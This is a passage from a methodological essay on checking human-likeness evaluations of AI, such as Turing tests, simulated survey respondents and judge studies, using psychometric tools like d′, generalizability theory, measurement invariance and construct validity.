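The distance is again total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. The benchmark replaces the denominator with an average over each dataset, because people sometimes do split evenly, which would make the denominator zero.

This rule penalises a machine for always giving the most common answer, which a typicality score rewards. If people choose A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a machine that always chooses A is at a distance of 0.40 from the human distribution. An even split between the three is at a distance of about 0.27, so the machine scores −50.

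The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Models predicted survey opinions better than choices such as whom to save in a moral dilemma. They were particularly bad at predicting people's answers to questions about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories. Asking for a specific group's answers usually lowered the score, by about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice but only about 1 for men and women.

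Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. The correlation between disagreement and improvement was −0.94 across groups of questions, and would be weaker across individual ones. A plausible reason is that a model's initial training rewards it for giving some probability to everything people write, while later training rewards finding one good answer.

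These scores don't measure how varied a model's own behaviour is. Hu and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B, because this worked better than using the probabilities of the models choosing each option. A model can correctly estimate that a third of voters disagree and still give the majority answer every time it plays a voter. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models describe groups' answers better than they simulate them.

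SimBench's leading models are also out of date. In the European study, Claude Opus 5.5's answers to opinion surveys had an average distance of 0.061 from real answers after it saw a few examples, so about 6% of its answers would have to change to match the real ones. But small distances can be easy to achieve. On another set of questions in that study, using the national figure for every group gave a distance of 0.056. Without a simple baseline like this for the same questions, it is hard to tell how much the model knows about each group.

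### Too little variety in simulated populations

When models answer as individual members of a population, their answers usually vary too little. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared simulated Americans with respondents to a national election survey across many demographic groups. On abortion, more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer in 40% of the real groups, compared with 80% of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Some real groups may have agreed this closely only because they were small, in which case the models exaggerated agreement even more than these figures suggest.

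Simulated people can still be useful if a researcher only needs averages. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers registered their predictions before asking real people 22 new questions. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71) but was much worse at ranking them by how much people disagreed (0.31, which did not meet the registered standard). Training on an earlier round of the survey fixed the ranking by disagreement, though the simulated people still agreed with one another too much.

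Park and colleagues measured the same problem in their agents. When the agents had only demographic information, the spread of their survey answers was 70% of people's. Adding interviews and other survey answers raised it to 87%. The agents' answers on different subjects were also too closely correlated, with an average correlation between pairs of answers of 0.36 for the demographic agents and 0.21 for the better-informed ones, compared with 0.12 for people. In five experiments, the demographic agents exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 and the better-informed agents by 4.9, so anyone who used these agents to plan an experiment would recruit far too few participants.

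A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve this. GPT-4o's demographic agents matched 56.2% of people's survey answers and lost little variety, while Claude Opus 5.5's matched 60.4% and lost much more. Accuracy and variety might conflict because, when an agent knows only someone's age, sex, race and politics, its best guess is the most common answer among similar people. Giving that answer for every member of the group produces the most exact matches but removes all disagreement within the group.

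## Checks on the judges and on the human comparison group

Records exist for only some of the human behaviour that developers want to simulate, so many evaluations will keep relying on judges. Psychometrics offers ways to check whether those judges can tell people from machines, and whether the people used for comparison are a fair benchmark.

### Signed d′ and control pairs

The easiest check is to calculate d′, a measure from signal detection theory. Researchers who have collected verdicts on both people and machines need no further data to calculate it, and should publish it with its sign and a margin of error. Reporting only that judges did "no better than chance" leaves out the sign, since the phrase is true both of judges who guessed and of judges who consistently picked the machine as the human.

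An average d′ of zero can also hide ability. If half the judges separate people from machines with a d′ of 1, and the other half make the same distinction backwards, with a d′ of −1, the group appears to be guessing even though half of its members can often spot the machine. Judges in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) did interpret similar cues in opposite ways. One thought a poem "too perfect to be AI", while another thought a poem "too perfect for a human". Judges also treated language errors as evidence for either side. Finding such disagreements requires far more verdicts from each judge than the four that Jones and Bergen collected.

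When judges in a side-by-side test know that each pair contains one person and one machine, one wrong verdict forces another. The first Loebner contest had the same weakness. Control pairs, which consist of two people or two machines, prevent this. Judges need to know that any combination is possible, and they should give a separate verdict on each party.

In *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*, Shah and Warwick describe how the organisers of the 2008 Loebner contest added 24 human-human pairs and some machine-machine pairs to the usual tests. One judge talked to two people at once and called one of them, an international student, a machine. The judge marked him down because he "missed some questions", even though there was no machine in the pair to make him look worse by comparison. The organisers had not explicitly told judges about the control pairs, so this judge may have assumed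 that one of the two had to be a machine.

With clear instructions, control pairs can distinguish several patterns that look alike in an accuracy figure. The percentages here are invented:

| Pattern | Called human in pairs of two people | Called human in pairs of two machines | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Bias towards "human" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Bias towards "machine" | 20% | 20% | 0 |
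| Correct discrimination | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Reversed discrimination | 55% | 75% | −0.55 |

Comparing these figures with those from the ordinary mixed pairs is also useful. If judges call people human 80% of the time in pairs of two people but only 40% of the time beside a machine, the direct comparison is lowering people's scores. The people would then be convincing enough, and the machine's above-human score would depend on judging the two side by side.

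### Describing the foils

Publishers of psychological tests describe their norm group, the people whose scores set the standard, because "above average" means little unless readers know whose average it is. Human foils have the same role in a human-likeness test, so researchers should report who the foils were, what instructions and payment they received, and how widely their scores varied.

Jones and Bergen report that their student foils received course credit and their online workers $13.75. Readers also need to know whether any payment depends on convincing the judge, since a fixed reward gives a foil little reason to try.

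The conditions people write under can noticeably shift their scores. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw pairs of documents and chose the one that seemed human. The writers worked under two levels of scrutiny, and one group's documents won 54.0% of their comparisons on average, compared with 45.9% for the other group's. Individual documents ranged from about 30% to 76.5%. All the writers had access to an AI chatbot, so part of this range may reflect how much they relied on it. One person who never messaged the chatbot wrote two documents, which won 72% and 76% of their comparisons.

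The raw range of foils' scores exaggerates how much foils differ, because some of the spread is due to luck. Each participant in Jones and Bergen's experiment was a foil in only four rounds. Even if every foil had a 50% chance of convincing each judge, their scores would have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Researchers should estimate how much variation remains after accounting for luck. They should also report how much of the benchmark comes from each person, since one patient supplied most of it in Colby's experiment with PARRY.

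Extra groups of foils can help explain why a machine came out ahead. If foils who earn a bonus for each judge they convince do as well as the machine, it probably beat ordinary foils because they didn't try hard enough. Experts, such as actors or people who have studied how judges decide, show how much skill can help a person seem human. These experts could receive the same persona instructions as the machine. Neither group should replace ordinary foils, because a machine that loses to an actor may still behave more like most people than the actor does.

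Including people who know the judge also helps check the test itself. A friend can mention a shared holiday, which a machine with no access to the judge's life can't do, so judges should recognise their friends nearly every time. If they don't, the test is probably too short or too restricted to reveal much about any participant.

### Generalizability theory

The usual margin of error for a win rate accounts for chance variation in the games people played, but not for how the result might change with a different prompt. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Robert Brennan developed in a 2001 book, deals with several such sources of error at once.

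The theory calls each source a facet. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the example of writing exams, in which the facets are tasks and raters. Examiners want to know how well a student writes in general, so they treat the few tasks and raters they used as a sample from a much larger set they could have used. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates how much the scores vary with each facet. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict the error of a planned design.

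Ignoring a facet can lead researchers to confident but contradictory conclusions. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. Two experimenters compare nouns with verbs on a language task, each using their own small selection of words. Both get statistically significant results, but in opposite directions. Their results hold for the words they chose but don't support a claim about nouns and verbs in general. A researcher who draws a conclusion about a model from one persona prompt makes the same mistake.

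In a human-likeness test, differences between systems are what researchers want to measure, while prompts, foils and judges contribute error. Whatever these facets don't explain is the residual, which includes the luck of each game. If each game scores 1 when the machine wins and 0 when it loses, the error variance of one system's win rate is:

error variance = (prompt variance / prompts) + (foil variance / foils) + (judge variance / judges) + (residual variance / games)

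Suppose a machine wins 60% of 250 games with one prompt, 150 foils and 150 judges. The variances in this example are invented, but they add up to 0.24, the total variance of a win-or-lose score at a 60% win rate.

| Source | Variance | Number used | Contribution to error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.020 | 1 | 0.02000 |
| Foils | 0.008 | 150 | 0.00005 |
| Judges | 0.012 | 150 | 0.00008 |
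| Residual | 0.20 | 250 | 0.00080 |
| Total | 0.24 | – | 0.02093 |

The standard error is the square root of the total variance, about 0.145. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 32% to 88%, so with a typical prompt the machine could easily be worse than people. If the researchers ignored prompt variance, they would calculate a standard error of 0.03 and an interval from 54% to 66%, and would conclude that the machine had beaten people.

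More participants hardly help, because nothing in the design reduces the contribution of a single prompt:

| Prompts | Foils | Judges | Games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 250 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 250 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 150 | 150 | 250 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 150 | 1 | 250 | 0.122 |

Spreading the same 250 games over ten prompts does far more good than running ten times as many games with one.

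Whether prompt variance counts as error depends on the claim. If the claim is only about GPT-4.5 with one persona prompt, the smaller standard error is the right one. But people often leave out the prompt when they state the result, and "GPT-4.5 is judged human more often than people" is a claim about the model, which needs the larger standard error. Choosing the prompt that did best in a pilot also adds a bias. In the example, the best of five prompts would on average beat a typical prompt by about 16 percentage points. Choosing the best prompt is fine for a study of how convincing a fraudster could make a model, but it exaggerates how human the model usually seems.

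The invented prompt variance is not obviously too high. It implies that win rates under two randomly chosen prompts would typically differ by about 16 points. GPT-4.5's win rates with and without its persona differed by 37 points, although those two prompts were not chosen at random. GPT-4.5 beat LLaMa by 17 points with the persona and trailed it by 2 points without, so the ranking of systems can also depend on the prompt. Jones and Bergen's statistical model allowed for differences between judges, but not between foils or prompts.

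Prompts don't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), in which language models did the rating, found that three families of prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sensibly recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use, to find where the variance comes from before running a full study.

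The pilot needs more than two or three prompts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that three phrasings of an instruction are too few to estimate the variance between prompts precisely. Even without other noise, a 95% interval for a standard deviation based on three prompts runs from about half the estimate to six times it. With ten prompts, the interval is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Several people should write the prompts independently, because ten rewordings of one persona would make the model look more stable than it is.

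### When the judge is a language model

The last row of the table of designs shows what might happen if one language model replaced all 150 human judges, assuming models differ from one another as much as people do. The standard error more than doubles because all of the judge variance remains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks. Some judges favour particular systems, and this error can be reduced by adding judges but not by adding test questions.

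Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that nine of twelve models graded essays reliably after a single reading. But on three of four sets of essays, even the best model was further from the reference scores than two trained human raters were from each other. The paper concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". The wording of the judge's instructions is another source of variation in scores, and repeating the same instructions can't measure it.

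### Equal scores for equally human people

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the construct have the same chance of getting each score, whatever group they belong to:

P(score | level of the construct, group) = P(score | level of the construct)

Differential item functioning is a failure of this kind in a single item. For example, a mathematics question about cricket might be harder for people who have never watched the game than for equally good mathematicians who have. To detect it, psychometricians first match people on mathematical ability, since groups may really differ in it, and then compare their answers to the question.

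Human-likeness tests avoid this difficulty if the construct is being human, because all the foils are equally human. Any difference between groups of foils that is too large to be chance then shows that the test is unfair to some of them. If the construct is resemblance to people in general, a researcher could argue that some groups really are further from the average, but few would want to defend a test that scores a seventy-year-old as less human for talking like other seventy-year-olds.

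To run this check, researchers recruit foils who differ in first language, expertise, age and neurotype (whether they are autistic, for example) and compare how often judges call each group human. They can then look for individual questions that cause the differences. A question about old television comedies, for example, might favor older local foils over everyone else. When judges ask whatever they like, researchers must first group the questions into broad categories.

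A lack of invariance can also create or remove an above-human score. Suppose that judges call native speakers human 80% of the time, learners 60% and a machine 70%. The same machine would score below people in a study that compared it with native speakers and above them in a study that compared it with learners.

### Who is mistaken for a machine

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, came close to testing for such differences with human judges. They edited half of a set of human-written press releases to sound more like AI, for example by replacing "friendly villagers" with "affable villagers". They attributed the texts to invented freelancers with different names and photographs.

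| Freelancers compared | Share suspected of using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Significant, with the gap mainly in texts edited to sound like AI |
| East Asian and White American | 42.0% and 35.1% | Not significant after allowing for writing style |
| White and Black | 40.2% and 37.2% | Not significant |

The experiment isolates the effect of a name and a face, because the texts were comparable. It can't detect bias against people who write differently, and that bias matters more in a typed conversation where the judge sees no name or face. Kadoma and colleagues also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, so people could be less suspicious in everyday life.

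Most of the evidence about writing style comes from automatic detectors. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) attributed the bias to learners' more limited vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors labelled more than half of the essays from an English test for non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren. False alarms fell when the researchers had ChatGPT make the learners' vocabulary sound more native, and rose when the schoolchildren's vocabulary was simplified, which is good evidence that word choice was a cause. The problem has persisted beyond those early detectors. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 test of sixteen systems that also labelled learners'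 essays as machine-written more often.

The evidence about autistic writers is weaker. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector from 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people as AI-generated, and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. These differences are statistically significant but small, and forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic. The claim that human readers make the same mistake is based on anecdotes.

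Human judges may not share a detector's bias, because they could easily take a language learner's mistakes as proof that the writer is human. *Emotion in the Turing Test* (Shah and Warwick, 2009) reports that at the 2006 Loebner contest, human foils who were not native English speakers still seemed better conversationalists than the machine. Human judges also differ widely from one another. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* describes five people with daily experience of language models who made one mistake on 300 articles, and a Japanese survey in which participants recognised human text only 31.5% of the time. Less experienced readers may misjudge a group of writers that experienced readers judge fairly, so researchers should check for bias with the kind of judge they intend to use.

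One way to find the cause of a difference between groups is to change a text's style but keep its author. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares detectors' scores for original and edited versions of academic texts by non-native speakers. Human judges could read the same pairs, with each judge seeing only one version. If editing closes the gap between groups, judges are reacting to the language rather than the topic.

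Some developers try to prevent the bias with instructions. For its human-likeness check, *Lost in the Request* (2026) tells the judge to accept non-native English and not to confuse authenticity with "fluency, correctness, or politeness". This clarifies what the score is supposed to measure, but a similar instruction to viewers wasn't enough in the 2020 gesture challenge. It would be better to test the judge on real messages by learners and native speakers and compare the verdicts.

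These errors already have consequences outside research. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026), writers say that editors who use detectors have falsely accused them. NPR (2025) reported on a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teachers accused her of using AI for three assignments. One teacher sent a screenshot of a detector result showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI, which, even taken at face value, means she probably hadn't.

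Accusations against autistic people and careful academic writers suggest that a formal or conventional style may make human writing more likely to be mistaken for AI output. In *Do AI Detectors Work?*, Davalos and Yin describe an autistic student whose teacher accused her of using AI after a detector flagged her work. In *Your Text Looks Like from GPT*, Karnaukh collected accounts from academics whose writing had seemed AI-generated to others. Neither source can establish how often this happens, because people who were never accused have no such experience to report.

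Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported a false accusation, and Black teenagers did so twice as often as White and Latino teenagers. Kadoma and colleagues found no such difference for Black freelancers. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since teachers know their students and may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to their writing. But the survey relied on self-reports, so it can't separate biased judgements of text from other unequal treatment.

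### Choosing checks on a small budget

Developers may object that all this costs too much for a routine evaluation. Human participants are expensive, but several of the checks need no extra ones. The analysis is also cheap: *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) fits a suitable model, with separate terms for different sources of variation, in a few lines of the free statistical language R. In rough order of value for money, the checks are:

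| Check | Main extra cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Signed d′ with a margin of error | None | The value is clearly negative, or zero hides judges who disagree |
| Description of the foils and their spread | A short questionnaire | A few people supply most of the benchmark, or foils had no reason to try |
| About ten independently written prompts | A few hours of writing | The win rate changes greatly from prompt to prompt |
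| Control pairs | Perhaps a fifth more games | People score much lower beside a machine than beside another person |
| Comparison of groups of foils | Hundreds more verdicts | One group scores lower, overall or on particular questions |
| Motivated, expert and familiar foils | Separate recruitment and higher pay | Effort closes the gap, or judges can't recognise their friends |

Comparing groups requires large studies because small ones miss large differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points, researchers need about 390 verdicts on each group, and more if many verdicts concern the same people. Researchers running smaller studies can still record the foils' first language and age and publish the individual verdicts, so that others can pool verdicts across studies.

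At minimum, a team should run the first three checks. A team that can test only one prompt should name that prompt in its claim and not generalise to the model. If anyone will use the verdicts to decide whether a real person is human or wrote their own work, the comparison of groups is also essential, because a biased test would harm the people it misjudges.

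## Checks on what the score means

Good judges, well-described foils and ten independent prompts make a score more trustworthy, but researchers still need to show that it supports the conclusion they want to draw. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats this validation as an argument with two stages. Researchers first state how they interpret the score and what they will use it for. They then examine each inference from the score to that use, because one weak step can undermine the conclusion.

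Kane usually distinguishes four steps. Scoring turns a performance into a number, and generalisation extends the number to other judges, questions and occasions. Extrapolation goes from the test to behaviour outside it, and the last step is a decision. Here are the steps behind two conclusions that people might draw from GPT-4.5's 73% win rate:

| Step | GPT-4.5 could deceive strangers in short chats | GPT-4.5 could replace people in research |
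|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A judge who picks GPT-4.5 believes it is the person | A judge who picks GPT-4.5 has seen it behave as people do |
| Generalisation | Other judges would make the same mistake | Judges would reach the same verdict with other prompts and topics |
| Extrapolation | People outside the experiment would make it too | GPT-4.5's survey answers and choices would match people's |
| Decision | Websites should prepare for impersonation | Researchers can recruit fewer people |

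The deception argument is fairly sound. A fraudster wants to influence what the other person believes, so it doesn't matter whether slang or a close resemblance produced the belief. The weakest step is extrapolating from the test to online fraud. Judges knew that one party was a machine, which should have made them more careful than most people online. But they also had to pick one party as the human, and picking GPT-4.5 over a dull stranger doesn't show that they would trust it with money. A study of fraud would need to measure how people acted on their beliefs.

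A perfect imitation would have tied with people, so GPT-4.5's clear win is evidence that it behaved differently from them. The research argument therefore fails at its first step, and adding more judges or prompts can't fix it.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply similar reasoning to benchmarks. A system that can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but solving them is much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They recommend narrowing the claim rather than discarding the test. The claim that judges picked GPT-4.5 over the person in 73% of short chats needs hardly any argument, because it only reports what happened.

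### Defining resemblance in advance

A broader claim needs a definition of what the test should measure. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a test. They propose that researchers first state which meaning of the idea they have chosen and which observable signs count towards it.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers might start by listing signs of it, such as comparing a group to animals. Someone could then point out that the list leaves out slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational". People without technical training can join this discussion, but they would find it much harder to spot the same omission in a finished classifier.

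A definition of human-likeness might name a population, such as American adults chatting with strangers, and describe what people say, how they write, how they respond to one another, how consistent each person is and how much people differ. Each part needs a target measured in people, such as the 6% of answers in which people contradicted themselves in the interviews by Kim and colleagues.

Psychometricians collect content evidence by checking whether a test covers every part of what it is meant to measure. A five-minute chat covers style and small talk, but a judge who meets one person and one machine learns almost nothing about how much people differ from one another.

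If researchers don't supply a definition, judges will use their own. Wallach and colleagues describe this problem in two stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted. Judges who must pick "the human" are in a similar position, because one may look for warmth and another for spelling mistakes.

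Missing definitions are common in AI evaluation. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none, and slightly under half came with no evidence or argument for their validity. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, since people disagree about most interesting human qualities. Having no definition is worse, because nobody can tell whether a surprising score comes from the system or from the judges' different ideas of what they are rating.

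### Finding out what judges respond to

After defining what judges should rate, researchers need to check what the judges actually rate. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) recommends watching people take a test. If students get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, a low score doesn't show that they are bad at mathematics. In a human-likeness test, researchers need to watch the judges as well as the people and machines they judge.

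In Cronbach and Meehl's example of an "empathy" test, psychologists had people observe someone briefly and predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. They treated accurate predictions as a sign of empathy, but a mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how each judge saw people in general, so they weren't good evidence of an ability to read a particular person. Similarly, a judge who expects everybody to write like a nineteen-year-old will seem perceptive when the foils are students and obtuse when the foils are forty-year-olds, even though the judge's ability to notice things hasn't changed.

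Asking judges for their reasons is easy, but people don't always know why they made a choice. The lens model that Miller and colleagues used for faces is more informative because it compares the cues judges rely on with the cues that actually distinguish human faces from generated ones. A better check still is an experiment in which researchers rewrite the machine's messages in plain English, keep the content the same and show the two versions to different judges. If the machine loses its lead in the rewritten version, the lead came from its style.

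Other researchers can run many of these checks if they have the individual conversations and verdicts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that some validity problems are visible only in data this detailed. For example, other researchers have used the transcripts Jones and Bergen released to test automatic detectors and to study which features distinguish the people from the machines.

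### One quality or several

Many evaluations average judges' answers to several questions into a single human-likeness score. This assumes that the questions all measure the same quality. Factor analysis tests this assumption by identifying groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together.

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. The survey had separate questions about how human the chatbot seemed (anthropomorphism), whether it understood the user's feelings and whether it shared them. The researchers expected these to measure three related qualities, but all the questions loaded on one factor (loadings from 0.59 to 0.74), which they named "Humanlikeness".

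If judges in other studies think the same way, a kind character will seem more human than a cold one, even though many real people are cold. A realistic simulation of a surgeon with a poor bedside manner might therefore get a lower score.

However, the survey compared users, most of whom were presumably describing their own favourite chatbot. People who are fond of a chatbot may rate it highly on everything, which would produce a single factor even if chatbots differ in how human and how empathetic they are. The new factor's estimated correlations with the survey's other six qualities, including trust and privacy, were also high, at 0.72 to 0.78. To find out whether systems vary along one dimension or several, researchers would need to have many people rate the same systems, then analyse each system's average ratings.

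*Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) reports a similar result for a questionnaire for users of AI companions. The initial 44 statements covered five aspects of companionship, but the answers from 467 people formed two factors. Banks had warned in advance that the five aspects overlapped, so finding only two factors wasn't a failure. She also compared the factors with related measures, such as how much users felt that they and the companion overlapped, and repeated the analysis with a second sample.

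Questions can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl point out that high internal consistency can even lower validity. Ten questions about spelling mistakes would agree with one another better than ten questions about different parts of human behaviour, but would be a worse measure of how closely a machine resembles people.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

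*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to separate a quality from the method used to measure it. Researchers measure several qualities with several methods each and compare the correlations. Different measures of the same quality should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different qualities should agree less, even if they use the same method (discriminant evidence).

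One reason to worry about method is the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. Campbell and Fiske reproduce data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test also meant to measure courtesy, so the ratings may have reflected popularity more than courtesy.

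For an invented example, suppose that judges rate 40 chatbots on resemblance to people, writing quality and stereotypicality. Researchers then measure the same qualities without judges. They compare the range of each chatbot's replies with people's, count its language errors, and record how often its characters have the commonest job and opinions for their age and sex. The correlations are:

| | Judged resemblance | Judged quality | Judged stereotypicality |
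|---|---|---|---|
| Judged quality | 0.70 | – | – |
| Judged stereotypicality | 0.55 | 0.40 | – |
| Measured resemblance | **0.20** | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Measured quality | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.25 |
| Measured stereotypicality | 0.45 | 0.25 | **0.55** |

Each bold figure is the correlation between two measures of the same trait, and Campbell and Fiske first require these correlations to be reasonably large. Writing quality and stereotypicality meet this requirement, but resemblance, at 0.20, does not. Each bold figure should also be higher than the others in its row and column within the lower three rows. Resemblance fails this test too, because the judges' ratings of it correlate more strongly with measured quality (0.50) and measured stereotypicality (0.45) than with measured resemblance.

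A harder check requires two measures of the same quality to agree more than judges' ratings of different qualities do. None of the three clearly passes, because judged resemblance and judged quality correlate at 0.70, higher than any bold figure. Campbell and Fiske thought most tests of individual differences would fail this check, so failing it is a common weakness and not enough on its own to discard a test.

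Finally, the qualities should be related to one another in the same way under both methods. Judges' ratings of resemblance and stereotypicality have a correlation of 0.55. If the measured versions had a correlation of −0.20, chatbots with more stereotyped characters would tend to be less like real people, even though judges tend to rate them as more like real people.

The matrix entries other than the 0.70 suggest that judges give credit for good writing whether or not the chatbot resembles people. A developer with only the judges' ratings would see the 0.70 and might conclude instead that better writing makes a chatbot more human. The gesture researchers faced the same problem when viewers' ratings of human-likeness and speech fit overlapped, and their mismatching method largely solved it.

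*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same principle to capability benchmarks. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should agree more with one another than with benchmarks of other abilities. This check is especially important for human-likeness evaluations because so many of them use a single method.

### Predicting something outside the test

Ratings are more useful if they predict something outside the evaluation. For a claim about fraud, this might be how many people reply to a message or follow its instructions. For a claim about research, it should be whether studies with simulated people reach the same results as studies with real ones. Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,052 real people, and these agents would make a good test. Judges could rate how human each agent seemed in conversation, and researchers could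 see whether the highest-rated agents also best reproduced the interviewees' survey answers.

The outside measure also has to be good. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's opinion, then learning that the psychiatrist had called an easy-going patient rigid after watching him straighten a desk blotter. Replacing one impression with another doesn't help much, so the outside measure should be as close as possible to the intended use.

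*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) shows why consistent ratings also need this check. Twenty-five older adults talked with a robot in Swedish and then rated the conversation. Five language models read translated transcripts, took the robot's role and estimated how each person had felt. The models gave very similar answers when they repeated the task, and their estimates of enjoyment correlated with people's own reports at 0.46 to 0.72.

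For comfort, however, the correlations ranged from −0.44 to −0.67. The more comfortable a model rated someone as being, the stranger that person tended to find the conversation. The researchers suggest that the models counted engagement as comfort. Scoring the question in the wrong direction would also produce negative correlations, so a repeat of the study should rule that out. Agreement between repeated ratings would not have revealed the problem, whatever its cause.

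### Imitators that should fail

Another check is to enter some deliberately poor imitators whose correct scores researchers can predict. Weizenbaum's typewriter, which imitated a silent patient by doing nothing, is the simplest. More useful ones copy some part of human behaviour perfectly and get the rest wrong:

| Imitator | Correct result in a test of resemblance |
|---|---|
| Gives the commonest human answer every time | Scores below people, and further below in longer tests |
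| Copies the opinions and style of whoever it meets | Scores below people once judges compare notes |
| Gives every judge the same real person's answers | Ties with people in one conversation, but fails as a simulated population |
| Takes each answer from a different real person | Ties on single answers, but fails when answers should fit together |
| Is secretly a real person from the same group as the foils | Ties with people in every comparison |

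If one of the first four imitators does well where it should fail, the test doesn't measure the part of human behaviour that the imitator lacks. This can happen even with a careful test. A judge who reads one conversation can't know that a hundred other judges have read the same answers, so rating single conversations can't detect the third imitator.

The secret person in the last row should win half of the forced choices, because both parties are human and come from the same group. If this person consistently wins more or less than half, the procedure must be affecting the scores. For example, the software might be delaying one party's replies.

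Most of these imitators are easy to build. A team that has collected people's answers already has the material for the first, third and fourth, although free conversation is harder to fake than answers to a fixed list of questions. Running them through a test won't reveal every problem, but a test that ranks any of them above real people isn't ready to be used on other systems.

### A rule for above-human scores

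These checks suggest that when a machine scores above people on a test of resemblance, researchers should investigate the result and not report it as greater human-likeness. This applies when the machine's whole margin of error is above parity, because a smaller lead could be luck.

Psychologists already distrust some results for being too good. Cronbach and Meehl expected older children to do better on intelligence tests, but they would have been suspicious of a question whose scores correlated 0.95 with age, because it would measure little besides age. Campbell and Fiske warned that a test can be invalid because it correlates too strongly with a test of something different.

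Researchers could start with the easiest checks. They can compare the machine's lead across groups of judges, count how often people and the machine show the cues that judges mention, and measure how much the machine varies between conversations. Until then, they can still report the result in a form that needs no explanation, such as "judges picked GPT-4.5 over the person in 73% of games".

The rule doesn't apply to claims about deception or entertainment. If the question is how many people a chatbot can fool, a higher win rate means it fools more of them.

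A chatbot that judges couldn't distinguish from people would win 50% of the time. Win rates of 73% and 36% both miss that mark, and 73% misses it by more. So although the rule requires a team to explain a 73% win rate but not a 36% one, it isn't punishing success at matching people.

A more serious objection is that developers could satisfy the rule by aiming for exactly 50%. They might reduce a chatbot's slang until its advantage disappeared, without making anything else about it more human. A tie is therefore weak evidence of resemblance unless the cues and the variation also match.

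### The checks applied to three studies

The same questions bring out different weaknesses in three of the best-known above-human results:

| | Three-party Turing test | Smallville interviews | GENEA gestures, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's result | GPT-4.5 won 73% of games | Full system would outrank crowdworkers about 88% of the time | Upper-body median of 69, against 63 for people |
| What judges decided | Which party was human | Which answers were most believable | How human silent movements looked |
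| Main omission | Variation between people | Resemblance to any real person | Fit between gestures and speech |
| Evidence from another method | A detector picked the person in 89% of transcript pairs | A study of the whole town found the characters too agreeable | Viewers preferred the matching speech at most 60.5% of the time, against about 75% for people |
| Sound use | Estimating how well a persona deceives strangers | Choosing a system for game characters | Choosing natural-looking movement for a silent character |
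| Unsound use | Replacing research participants | Predicting what real people would do | Claiming that a character gestures as people do |

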